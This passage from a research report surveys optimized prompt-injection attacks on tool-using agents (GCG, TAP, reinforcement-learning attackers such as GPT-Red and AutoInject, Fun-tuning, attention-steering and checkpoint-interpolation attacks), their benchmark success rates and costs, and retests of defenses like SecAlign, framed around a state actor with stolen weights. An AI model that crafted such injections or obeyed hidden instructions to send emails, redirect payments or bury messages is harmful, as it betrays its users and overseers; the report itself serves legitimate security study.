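Unlike a program that swaps tokens, a language model has learned what emails and orders look like from millions of examples, so an attacker can ask one to write the injection and revise it after each failure. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the most widely used version of this method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). Like GCG, TAP was first developed to find jailbreaks.

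TAP uses three language models: an attacker, an evaluator, and the target. In each round, the attacker writes several variations of its current best attempts. The evaluator throws out those that look unlikely to work, and the program sends the rest to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's replies. If no attempt has succeeded, the highest-scoring ones become the starting points for the next round, and the attacker can see its earlier attempts and the target's replies to them.

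The method often needed fewer than 30 queries to jailbreak a leading model of the time. Its success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48% when the program wrote only one variation per round. When the program discarded no variations, the success rate stayed close to 84%, but it took nearly twice as many queries.

Hofer and colleagues adapted TAP to agents. After each attempt, their attacker model received the agent's reply, any tool calls and a score from 1 to 10, which gave partial credit when the agent showed some intention of following the injection. They kept at most eight attempts from each round and stopped after five rounds, so a search could try roughly a hundred texts, compared with GCG's 205,000. Against the weaker of their targets, the first or second text often worked.

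TAP has its own objective gap, because the evaluator scores the agent's first reply, which may not match what the agent ends up doing. On one small model, nearly half of the attacks that the evaluator judged successful actually failed. An attacker with a copy of the model could avoid this by letting the agent finish the task in a simulated office and checking whether the email went out, though each trial would take longer.

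Attacker models also sometimes refuse, because their developers trained them not to help with attacks. A few produced a properly formatted injection that warned the target not to trust it. These refusals slowed the search but didn't stop it, and a state could use a model not trained to refuse.

Stronger attacker models write more successful injections, especially universal ones. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with the stronger GPT-5 as the attacker, the success rate of universal injections against a small open model roughly quadrupled. Someone who steals a frontier model could therefore use it as a capable attacker model as well as the target, but would first have to train away its refusals.

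### Training an attacker by trial and error

TAP's attacker model learns only within a single search, from the record of its earlier attempts. With reinforcement learning, the attacker model itself changes. It writes many injections, a program tests them on the target agent, and training adjusts the attacker's own weights so that it writes more texts like those that worked. If $\pi_\phi$ is the attacker model and $r(x)$ is 1 when the injection $x$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the aim is

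$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\phi}\big[r(x)\big]$$

Training raises the average success rate of the injections the attacker model writes. The program can reward exactly what the attacker wants, such as an email arriving at a certain address, because it doesn't need a target sentence. *PISmith* (2026) and Chen and colleagues both set up the problem this way and assume the attacker can only query the target model.

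The difficulty is that at first almost nothing works. Both use a training method called GRPO, which generates a group of texts and compares each one's reward with the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of text $i$ in a group of $K$. Training makes texts that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely. But if only one text in a thousand succeeds, a group of eight has less than a 1% chance of containing a success. In the remaining groups all eight rewards are zero, so the model gets no training signal.

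Chen and colleagues dealt with this by having another language model compare each new text with the best one so far and estimate which was more likely to succeed. Even two failures then get different scores, so the attacker model can improve before its first success. Their attacker model had 1.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and used at most 260 trials for each pair of user task and attacker's request. They could also train strings offline on substitute tasks and models, then use them without feedback from the real target. An attacker with a stolen copy would work the same way but could train the strings on a copy of the target itself.

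### What OpenAI built to attack its own models

OpenAI trains the most powerful attackers of this kind that researchers have described, and uses them to find weaknesses in its products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains why the company chose reinforcement learning to train the attacker it uses against its browser agent. A harmful task can take tens or even hundreds of steps, and the attacker finds out only at the end whether it succeeded, so a loss calculated on the agent's first sentence is a poor predictor of the outcome.

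OpenAI's attacker can test an injection in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator runs the browser agent on the planted text and returns everything the agent did, along with its full reasoning. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to customers, and it describes access to it as an "asymmetric advantage" over outside attackers. A thief with the weights would have the same advantage, because the reasoning is text that the model writes before its answer, and anyone running the model can read it to see where an injection failed.

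In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a larger successor. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. In each round, a program chose a task and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red practiced on the defender and then submitted its final text. It earned a reward if the defender carried out the harmful action, while the defender earned one for resisting and finishing its original task. The program rejected any attack that changed something a real outsider couldn't reach.

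GPT-Red had to find new approaches as the defenders improved. Its early injections were crude commands to ignore previous instructions, and more complex ones appeared only later in training. Attackers that OpenAI trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow range of tricks, while those trained against many learned to probe each defender for its specific weaknesses.

Feedback on each attempt matters as well as training. In a separate test, Wallace and colleagues had an untrained attacker model either revise one attack after each reply or make the same number of independent attempts. Revising worked better, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. This favors a thief, because nobody limits how often they can query the stolen copy.

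OpenAI also tried the method on a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red was given a description of the agent and a simulation to practice on. It then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. An attacker would presumably find a military office harder to simulate than a vending machine.

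OpenAI has the weights of its own models and could have used gradients. Instead, it designed GPT-Red to work through queries, usually with access to the probabilities of the output tokens, partly to imitate a realistic outsider. Wallace and colleagues also note that gradient-based methods often need many queries and don't transfer easily to new models and settings.

### Token noise and office prose

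Of the two injections that worked in the networking-event case, GCG produced the jumbled one and TAP the fluent one. GCG's output is usually a jumble because its loss depends only on the agent's response, not on readability. A few fragments do make sense, such as one Hofer and colleagues found that resembled an agreement to send an email. This suggests that the search had identified wording associated with using the email tool.

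Software can spot this kind of noise with a measure called perplexity. A filter runs a language model over the text and checks how predictable each token is:

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

If every token in a string has a probability of 1 in 20, the string's perplexity is 20; at 1 in 10,000, it is 10,000. Ordinary prose has a much lower perplexity than a string of random-looking tokens. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that readable attacks are harder to detect because their perplexity is close to that of normal text.

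Hofer and colleagues divide TAP's injections into two types. Coercive injections are written as commands from an authority to drop the current task. They worked well on a small open model, but GPT-5 mostly ignored them. The injections that worked on GPT-5 presented the harmful action as a normal part of the document or as a step the agent had to complete before finishing the user's task. A filter that detects commands to override earlier instructions wouldn't catch these.

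The second type would suit the pump bid, because bids are full of legitimate instructions about payment, delivery and paperwork. One more instruction wouldn't stand out, even to a contracting officer who read the whole appendix. Token noise would look strange, so the service would have to put it where people don't look, such as in hidden text. Hidden noise might be enough for an inbox that only an agent reads.

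### Which methods need the weights?

Only GCG strictly requires the weights. For the other methods, a copy mainly gives the attacker better feedback and as many private trials as they can run.

| Method | What it needs from the target | What a stolen copy adds | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | Gradients, which require the weights | The ability to run the method at all | Token noise around a plain request |
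| Random token swaps | The probabilities of the target tokens | Full probabilities, which a provider may hide | Token noise |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | The agent's replies | Hidden reasoning, and no limit on queries | Fluent prose |
| Reinforcement learning | A sign of whether the action happened, over many trials | A private place to run those trials, with hidden reasoning and probabilities | Often fluent text that imitates normal content |

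A service could also have its staff write injections by hand and test them on the copy. Nasr and colleagues note that skilled humans routinely do better than automated attacks.

### What does a search cost?

Hofer and colleagues ran each search on one Nvidia H200, a data-center chip for AI. Their open target models had about four billion parameters. Finding an injection for one task took TAP about 0.6 hours and GCG about 1.5 hours. Finding a universal injection took TAP about 2.4 hours and GCG about 21.9 hours, because GCG had to test candidates on all 18 training combinations. The TAP times exclude most of the work done by its attacker and evaluator, which were commercial OpenAI models.

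A frontier model would cost more to attack, because the computing time for each run grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses per token. If a stolen model used a hundred times as many parameters per token as the models in these tests, a GCG search would take about 150 chip-hours for one task and 2,200 for a universal string. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, those searches would cost about $600 and $8,800. The service would also need enough chips to hold the model. The H200s in these tests had 144 gigabytes of memory each, so every terabyte of weights would fill seven of them, and the search itself would need more memory. Long documents and hidden reasoning would raise the cost further, perhaps several times over.

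Training something like GPT-Red takes far more computing power. Wallace and colleagues report that it took about as much as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which few organizations could match. OpenAI needed an attacker that could handle many kinds of tasks and defenders, while the service in the pump example needs only one paragraph that works on one model. The service might also be able to skip the training by stealing GPT-Red, which is itself a set of weights. An intruder who could copy OpenAI's other models would have good reason to look for it.

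## How often do optimized injections hijack tool-using agents?

Searching for an effective injection on a stolen copy of a model might cost an intelligence service a few thousand dollars. The success rate of the resulting text depends mostly on the model. Hofer and colleagues tried two search methods, and the better one hijacked a small open model in about 45% of trials but GPT-5 in less than 5%. Some newer frontier models resist even better, although their failure rates rise when the attacker can keep trying.

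### How AgentDojo checks that an action happened

Many of these figures come from AgentDojo, the test environment that Hofer and colleagues used. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated workplaces: an office with email, a calendar and file storage; a bank account; a travel agency; and a team on the chat service Slack. The agent has tools that read and change the records in each. Every test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks how many appointments they have today, while the attacker has planted an instruction in the records for the agent to email them a security code. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs, and later versions have more than 900 pairs.

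After the agent finishes, a short program compares the records with the attacker's goal. If the goal was an email to a certain address, the program checks whether the agent sent that email. The attack fails if the agent says it will send the email but doesn't, or if it gets the address wrong. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use another language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. A separate check tests whether the agent also completed the user's task.

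This strict rule can make an agent look safer than it is. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, under the default settings. But according to the logs, the model had often put off a payment to ask for more details. The testers then told the agent that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. GPT-5 asked similar questions in the tests by Hofer and colleagues, even when the injection told it not to. In a chat window, a question like that probably ends the attack, because the user sees it. Nobody watches the depot's procurement inbox, so its operator may well have told the agent to act without asking.

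AgentDojo also leaves out two things that matter to a government office. It puts the planted text where the agent will come across it during the task, so the attacker doesn't need a search to retrieve it. Its attacker goals are actions such as payments and emails, so the results are little evidence of how often injections would slant a summary.

In the original 2024 tests, a manually written message telling the agent to do the attacker's task first worked less than 25% of the time against the best agents. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack. Debenedetti and colleagues thought this was because weaker models often botched the attacker's task even when they tried to do it. The attacks rarely worked when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code.

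### Gradient search and tree search on the same tasks

Hofer and colleagues picked five user tasks and four attacker goals from each workplace, for a total of 80 pairs. They ran each search four times from different starting points and tried each resulting text six times, because an agent can act differently each time. Their main open target was Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba.

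On that model, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) succeeded in 23.0% of trials when it optimized a string for one pair and 24.1% when it optimized a universal string. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) succeeded in 44.6% and 45.2%, respectively. Chen and colleagues report success rates of 11.2% for the attacker's request in plain words and 9.7% for the same request surrounded by random characters. Adding random characters therefore didn't raise the success rate, but adding characters optimized by GCG roughly doubled it.

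Success rates varied widely between workplaces. On Slack, TAP's single-task injections worked about 67% of the time, and even a plain request worked about 25% of the time. The simulated office was the hardest to attack, and plain requests there almost never worked. It was also the only workplace where universal GCG strings matched or beat TAP. Most of the government agents described earlier handle mail and documents, so the office results are more relevant to them than the average is.

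GPT-5 was much harder to hijack. TAP succeeded in 4.5% of trials with single-task injections and 4.7% with universal ones. Hofer and colleagues couldn't run GCG on GPT-5 because they didn't have its weights, and strings GCG had optimized on the small models hardly ever worked on GPT-5.

GPT-5's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Across the four searches, universal injections worked at least once on 30% of the pairs, and single-task ones on about 14%. If that 14% accounts for all the successes behind the 4.5% average, the injections worked on those pairs about a third of the time. The average therefore understates the success rate for an attacker who can find out in advance which tasks are vulnerable.

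In one successful attack on GPT-5, the user had asked the agent to deal with a bill, and the injection looked like ordinary payment instructions. GPT-5 noted that the account number looked nonstandard and asked for confirmation, but it still used the attacker's payment details in the task. The user would have caught this with a careful check but might have approved it in a hurry.

### What the gradients added

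Hofer and colleagues compared gradient-guided and random token swaps on Qwen3-4B in the Slack and office settings. Random swaps succeeded in about 33% of trials, compared with about 25% for gradient-guided swaps. Random swaps also succeeded at least once on about 67% of the pairs, compared with 50% for gradient-guided swaps.

Their explanation is that the loss varies so much from one string to the next that the local gradient is a poor guide. If so, following the gradient takes the search to nearby improvements that don't lead to further ones, while random swaps explore more widely. Hofer and colleagues suggest that an attacker with a fixed budget may do better running many separate searches than one long one.

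This suggests that unlimited private trials may be more useful to a thief than gradients. Both versions relied on the loss, which a stolen copy always provides.

The quality of the proposed injections also matters a great deal, since TAP beat GCG with far fewer trials. Against GPT-5, TAP's universal injections worked 0.4% of the time when GPT-5-mini wrote them and 4.7% when GPT-5 did. The gradient test covers only one small model and one loss function. Outside researchers can't repeat it on a closed frontier model because it requires the weights.

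### Reading Gemini's loss from outside

For a while, ordinary customers could estimate the loss of a closed commercial model. Google let developers fine-tune Gemini, or train it further on their own examples, and reported the loss during training. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) submitted candidate injections as training examples, each paired with the response they wanted. They set the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, close to zero. The model barely changed, so each reported loss was roughly that candidate's loss on the original Gemini. Google returned the losses in scrambled order, but the scrambling was the same for every job of a given size, and the researchers worked out a good approximation of it.

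The experiment started with 40 handwritten injections, each wrapped in 40 optimized tokens. Optimization raised the success rate from 27.5% to about 65% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and from 42.5% to 82% on the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. When the search was repeated with random numbers in place of the reported losses, it still reached 43.8% on Flash and 61.3% on Pro. A little under half of the improvement therefore came from trying many variants and keeping the best, and the rest came from using the losses to guide the search. Together with the gradient test by Hofer and colleagues, this suggests that scoring candidate injections helps an attacker considerably, even if gradients don't.

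These percentages aren't comparable with AgentDojo's. In most cases, the injection only had to make Gemini give a wrong answer about a document, without using any tools, and another language model judged the result. Labunets and colleagues also counted the best version they found of each injection. Injections that tried to send the user to a phishing page worked in only about 10% to 20% of cases.

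Google blocked this attack in April 2025 by disallowing very small learning rates and requiring batches of at least four examples, which stopped attackers from matching losses to individual candidates. The attack had cost almost nothing, but it took 16 to 60 hours per injection. Someone with the weights could calculate the same loss directly, without noise or delay.

Google had less success in its own tests of Gemini 1.5 Flash, according to a Google report cited by Labunets and colleagues. Google ran an automated search, with internal access and 15 million queries, for universal strings that would make the model disclose sensitive information. Those strings worked only 0% to 9% of the time. The search conditions were closer to a thief's than those of most published tests, so inside access doesn't guarantee a good universal injection. Labunets and colleagues had an easier task because they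 optimized each injection for a single case.

### AutoInject and IterInject

AutoInject is the attacker model that Chen and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. They ran it on AgentDojo against several commercial models and compared it with six handwritten templates. *IterInject*, by a separate group (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), rewrites injections without training a model. It starts with disguises from a public attack competition, such as a fake system message or a fake error-recovery step. After each attempt, a program records whether the agent obeyed, partly obeyed, detected the attack or ignored it. A language model reads that record and writes a new version. When a batch of disguises fails, it invents another from the failures. For each new goal, IterInject first tries the disguises that worked on earlier goals.

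| Method | Target model | Handwritten text | Optimized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInject | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| AutoInject | GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| AutoInject | GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| AutoInject | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| IterInject | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 47.8% |
| IterInject | Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 32.4% |
| IterInject | MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 26.5% |
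| IterInject | GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 17.5% |

The AutoInject rows use the best template for each model. The Claude result covers only the banking tasks, and the model ran behind an extra Amazon filter that probably lowered the rate.

Optimization helped against every model in the table, including several much larger than the four-billion-parameter ones. But some of AutoInject's advantage comes from having up to 260 tries per pair, while the templates were fixed. Chen and colleagues measured this effect on GPT-5-nano's banking tasks, where sampling many candidates from the untrained attacker model succeeded 17.4% of the time and the full method succeeded 36.6% of the time.

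Chen and colleagues also report that AutoInject did better than TAP on Qwen3-4B, with 42.5% against 36.6%, when TAP used GPT-5-mini as the attacker. With GPT-5 as the attacker, TAP reached 44.6%, so AutoInject has no clear lead on small models. AutoInject's result is still impressive because its attacker model has only 1.5 billion parameters.

AutoInject's injections seldom interfered with the user's task. GPT-5-nano completed 90% of user tasks while under attack and 80% without an attack, because Chen and colleagues had also rewarded the attacker for injections that let the agent finish the user's task. A user who gets what they asked for has little reason to read the logs. An attacker can't normally see whether a stranger's task succeeded, but they could check every time if they ran a private copy of the model in a simulated office.

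IterInject's results show why an attacker might combine human ideas with automated search. On InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark in which the agent receives a single poisoned tool result, the original handwritten text never got Qwen3.5-27B to take a harmful action. Repeatedly rewriting the text raised the success rate to 18%, adding a disguise without rewriting raised it to 24%, and doing both raised it to 67%.

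As in the tests by Hofer and colleagues, the simulated office was the hardest setting to attack. IterInject's average success rate across the four models was 11% there and 54% in banking. Chen, Chen and colleagues think the banking goals succeeded more often because they looked more like requests a user might make. If so, the front company's injection would be more likely to work if it told the depot's agent to mark a rival's bid as late than if it asked for a password.

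IterInject also achieved five of nine attacker goals against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The testers ran Claude Code with MiniMax-M2.1 instead of a Claude model, so the result reveals little about Claude. They also set Claude Code to approve every permission request automatically. Even so, IterInject did not fully achieve any of the three goals that involved lasting changes to files.

### Where frontier models stand

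The largest public test of commercial models used human attackers. Gray Swan, a security company, offered $40,000 in prizes for hijacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The organizers worked with the British and American government AI institutes and with several of the companies whose models they tested. In most scenarios, participants had to get the agent to do something harmful without any sign of it appearing in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the user asked about urgent emails, and a fake marketing email had to make the agent mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

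The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, so the participants didn't run out of attacks that worked.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on an agent's single-turn vulnerability, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they needed. The participants' knowledge supports that description, but their number of attempts doesn't. They averaged fewer than 600 attempts each, spread over many models and scenarios, and a program running on a stolen copy could make far more against one model in one scenario.

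Developers also publish injection tests in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, quotes the card's figures, which come partly from a benchmark run by Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives older Gray Swan results, and VentureBeat covers a test from the Opus 4.6 card in which the agent operated a computer through its screen.

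| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen use, safeguards on | – | 57.1% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
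| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark (Meta), newer benchmark | – | 16.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), newer benchmark | – | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |

The tests used different attacks, so comparing rows from different tests doesn't show how much models improved. The setting matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test, although the screen-use attacks usually succeeded eventually. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. According to the same article, OpenAI had said the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

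Anthropic's models, including Opus 5, lead the newer benchmark by a wide margin, but GenAI.mil doesn't offer them, and offices that use other models get little benefit from that resistance. Government versions may not behave exactly like commercial ones, and suppliers update them. OpenAI describes its newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

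### Why a low rate can be enough

If an injection succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes $k$ of them succeeds at least once with probability

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt against Opus 4.5 independently had a 4.7% chance of success, 38% of attacks would succeed within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because injections almost never work in some scenarios and work quickly in others. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker less than they would if attempts were independent, but a hundred attempts still raised the success rate from 4.7% to 63%.

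An attacker can also send the same text to many agents. If each agent had a 0.2% chance of being hijacked, a thousand agents would produce two hijackings on average. The number would probably vary a lot from text to text, because if the agents ran the same model on similar tasks, one text might work on most of them or on none. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that even a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker represents "meaningful risk".

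A thief can try many texts on the stolen copy and send only the one that worked best. The one-attempt column is therefore a poor measure of the danger, because it averages over many texts that the thief would have thrown away. The published tests also stop at 15, 100 or 200 attempts, so they don't show how far the rates would rise over the hundred thousand or so attempts that a private search could make.

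A thief who practiced on the stolen copy would be attacking the model alone and would still learn nothing about safeguards that run outside it. Anthropic tested how much such safeguards help in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with the company's improved safeguards.

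## Why have trained resistance and filters failed against determined attackers?

Anthropic tested its browser safeguards against an attacker that could adapt to them. Researchers who propose a new defense often skip this step. They test it against a fixed list of known injections or an unmodified search program, and report that almost nothing gets through. When other researchers tried harder to break the same defenses, their attacks usually worked more than 90% of the time.

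Some of these defenses train the model to ignore instructions in outside text. Others add warnings to the model's prompt or use a filter to catch such instructions.

### How StruQ and SecAlign train a model

Much of the evidence on training comes from StruQ and SecAlign, two defenses with public code. Both put one reserved marker before the user's instruction and another before the data, and delete these markers from incoming text so that an outsider can't fake them. The model learns to obey what follows the first marker and to treat everything after the second as material to work on.

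*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), which comes from a different group than AutoInject, creates its training examples with a short script. The script takes an ordinary example from a public collection, such as a request for a program that checks whether a number is prime, and adds an unrelated question to the end of the data, such as whether dinosaurs exist. The right response, $y_w$, is the program, and the wrong one, $y_l$, is an answer about dinosaurs. The collection already contains a good answer to each question, so nobody has to write the responses.

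StruQ trains only on the right response. If $x$ is the whole input, including the planted question, training lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}}=-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Chen and colleagues argue that this isn't enough. A language model can write an enormous number of different responses, so making one more likely has little effect on the probability of another. SecAlign therefore also makes the wrong response less likely, using a method called direct preference optimization:

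$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecAlign}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $P_{\text{ref}}$ comes from the model before this training, $\beta$ is a constant set to 0.1, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the model shifts toward the right response and away from the wrong one. SecAlign adjusts fewer than 0.5% of the model's weights.

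To test the result, Chen and colleagues took 208 tasks and planted an instruction to print the word "Hacked" at the end of the data. An attack succeeded if the response began with that word. Handwritten injections fooled the undefended models more than half the time and never fooled SecAlign. StruQ also stopped them effectively. Optimized injections did better, and these are the highest success rates Chen and colleagues found with any of three search programs:

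| Defense | Mistral (7 billion parameters) | Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 97% |
| StruQ | 27% | 45% |
| SecAlign | 1% | 8% |

StruQ's near-zero attack success rates applied only to handwritten injections, while SecAlign seemed to resist optimized ones too. Chen and colleagues saw this as a hint that a language model could be made secure against prompt injection. They used an improved version of SecAlign to build Meta SecAlign, an open model with 70 billion parameters. AgentDojo's fixed injections succeeded against it 2% of the time.

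### What the first tests left out

Chen and colleagues gave their attacker the model's weights, which they noted real attackers typically don't have, so their test assumed something like a theft. But all three search programs were older than SecAlign, so none was designed to exploit how it works.

In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) objected that getting a model to print one particular word is too narrow a test, because a model might resist that instruction and still follow others. They used a wider range of tasks and planted instructions, and reported that StruQ and SecAlign remained vulnerable even to known attacks. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, a similar kind of training that the company uses in its own models, was also vulnerable to them.

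Jia and colleagues also dispute the claim that SecAlign leaves the model as useful as before. Chen and colleagues measured usefulness by having a language model compare each answer with one from an older model, and the defended and undefended versions won about equally often. Jia and colleagues point out that two models can both outperform a weak model and still perform poorly. They recommend testing on tasks with known right answers, and report that StruQ and SecAlign substantially reduce a model's general abilities. If they are right, an office that adopts this kind of defense will get worse work from its model.

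### Steering the model's attention

Someone with the weights can see how much attention the model gives each part of its input. Pandya and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, used this to attack both defenses. They reasoned that a model would follow the planted instruction if it attended to nothing else, since no other text would then influence its response. Their program searches for tokens that shift the model's attention from the user's instruction to the planted one.

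When the model is about to write a token, it divides its attention among all the earlier ones. It does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and in each head the shares add up to 1. If $a^{(h)}_j$ is the share that head $h$ gives to token $j$, and $J$ is the set of tokens in the planted instruction, the program minimizes

$$\sum_{h} w_h\Big(1-\sum_{j\in J}a^{(h)}_j\Big)$$

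This loss reaches zero when every head it includes attends only to the planted instruction. A typical model has more than a thousand heads, and most have little influence on any given response. The weight $w_h$ therefore measures how much a small change in head $h$ would shift the probability of the target word, and the program ignores the least influential three quarters of the heads. After searching with this loss for a while, the program switches to the usual GCG loss and continues from the best string it has found.

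Pandya and colleagues tested the attack on 40 of the tasks Chen and colleagues had used and compared it with GCG under the same conditions.

| Free tokens | Mistral with SecAlign: GCG | Mistral with SecAlign: attention attack | Llama-3 with SecAlign: GCG | Llama-3 with SecAlign: attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 25 | 57.5% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| 35 | 70% | 82.5% | 45% | 72.5% |

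Chen and colleagues had allowed their attacker 20 tokens. At that length the attention attack broke the Mistral version but succeeded only 20% of the time on Llama-3. Five more tokens raised that rate to 57.5%, though they went in front of the planted instruction, so their position may also have helped. Even plain GCG did much better with 35 tokens than with 20. An attacker who writes an email or a bid can easily add 15 tokens, so the low rates first reported for SecAlign depended partly on a limit that real attackers don't face.

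StruQ was weaker. GCG alone, with 20 tokens, broke 28 of the 40 tasks on Mistral and 23 on Llama-3. The attention attack then broke 10 of the remaining 12 on Mistral and 8 of the remaining 17 on Llama-3.

This attack needs the weights, because a provider doesn't show customers its model's attention. It runs about half as fast as GCG, and its memory use grows with the square of the input's length, which would be a problem with a long bid. Pandya and colleagues tested it only with a fixed target word. Stealing data would be harder, because the target response would depend on what the agent had read.

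### Attacking a model's earlier versions

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. In defensive training, injections still work on early checkpoints, while later ones resist them better. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) used this progression to find injection strings that a search on the finished model almost never finds.

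The researchers, at Imperial College London, run GCG on an early checkpoint until it finds a string that works. They then start the search on the next checkpoint from that string, repeating this until they reach the finished model. Neighboring checkpoints have nearly the same weights, so a string that works on one is probably close to a string that works on the next. GCG normally starts from a row of exclamation marks, and several researchers have found that its success depends heavily on where it starts.

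On 50 tasks per model, this method succeeded up to 100% of the time against StruQ and up to 96% against SecAlign. Ordinary GCG succeeded 6% of the time against the SecAlign version of Llama-3. It barely improved when Yang and colleagues ran it for as many steps as their own method, so their method's advantage came from its better starting points.

Because a single planted instruction might be too few for a fair test, they also ran 20 tasks, each with a different one. Against the Llama-3 version, the checkpoint method succeeded 80% of the time and ordinary GCG succeeded 15% of the time.

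The method also produced universal strings. Yang and colleagues optimized one string on ten tasks and tried it on 198 others, where it worked 75.3% of the time. A string from ordinary GCG never worked. This result matters more to the intelligence service behind the pump bid than the results for single tasks, because the service has to guess the officer's question. The universal string worked less often on kinds of tasks that weren't in the search. Some strings also worked on a related model.

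They intended the method as a test for developers, who have the checkpoints, and they assumed that real attackers don't. But they also ran a version without checkpoints, and this is the experiment that comes closest to a theft. They took the published Llama-3 model and its SecAlign version and calculated a series of models in between:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_{\text{undefended}}+t\,\theta_{\text{defended}},\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

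At $t=0$ this gives the undefended model, at $t=1$ the defended one, and at $t=0.5$ a model whose weights are the average of the two. Yang and colleagues calculated 51 such models and used them in place of real checkpoints. The attack succeeded on 18 of 20 tasks, or 90%. With so few tasks, the true rate could be from about 70% to 97%, but even 70% is far above ordinary GCG's 6%.

A thief would need both the defended and the undefended weights to do this, and a customer's copy contains only the defended ones. An intruder in the developer's own network might find earlier versions stored near the final one. If the developer built its model on an open one, as Meta did, the undefended version is already public.

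Yang and colleagues tried interpolation on only one model, with eight billion parameters, and it's unclear whether it would work on a frontier model. SecAlign makes a small, separate change to a finished model, so the defended and undefended versions are close together. A frontier developer may mix resistance to injections with many other kinds of training, in which case no earlier version would differ from the final one only in its resistance.

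### Twelve defenses tested again

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did the broadest retest in October 2025. They chose 12 published defenses, most of whose original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to break it. They chose from gradient searches, attackers trained by reinforcement learning, a search program in which a language model proposes changes to the attack, and human attackers.

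Ten of the 12 defenses deal with prompt injection.

| Defense | What it does | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to pay more attention to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
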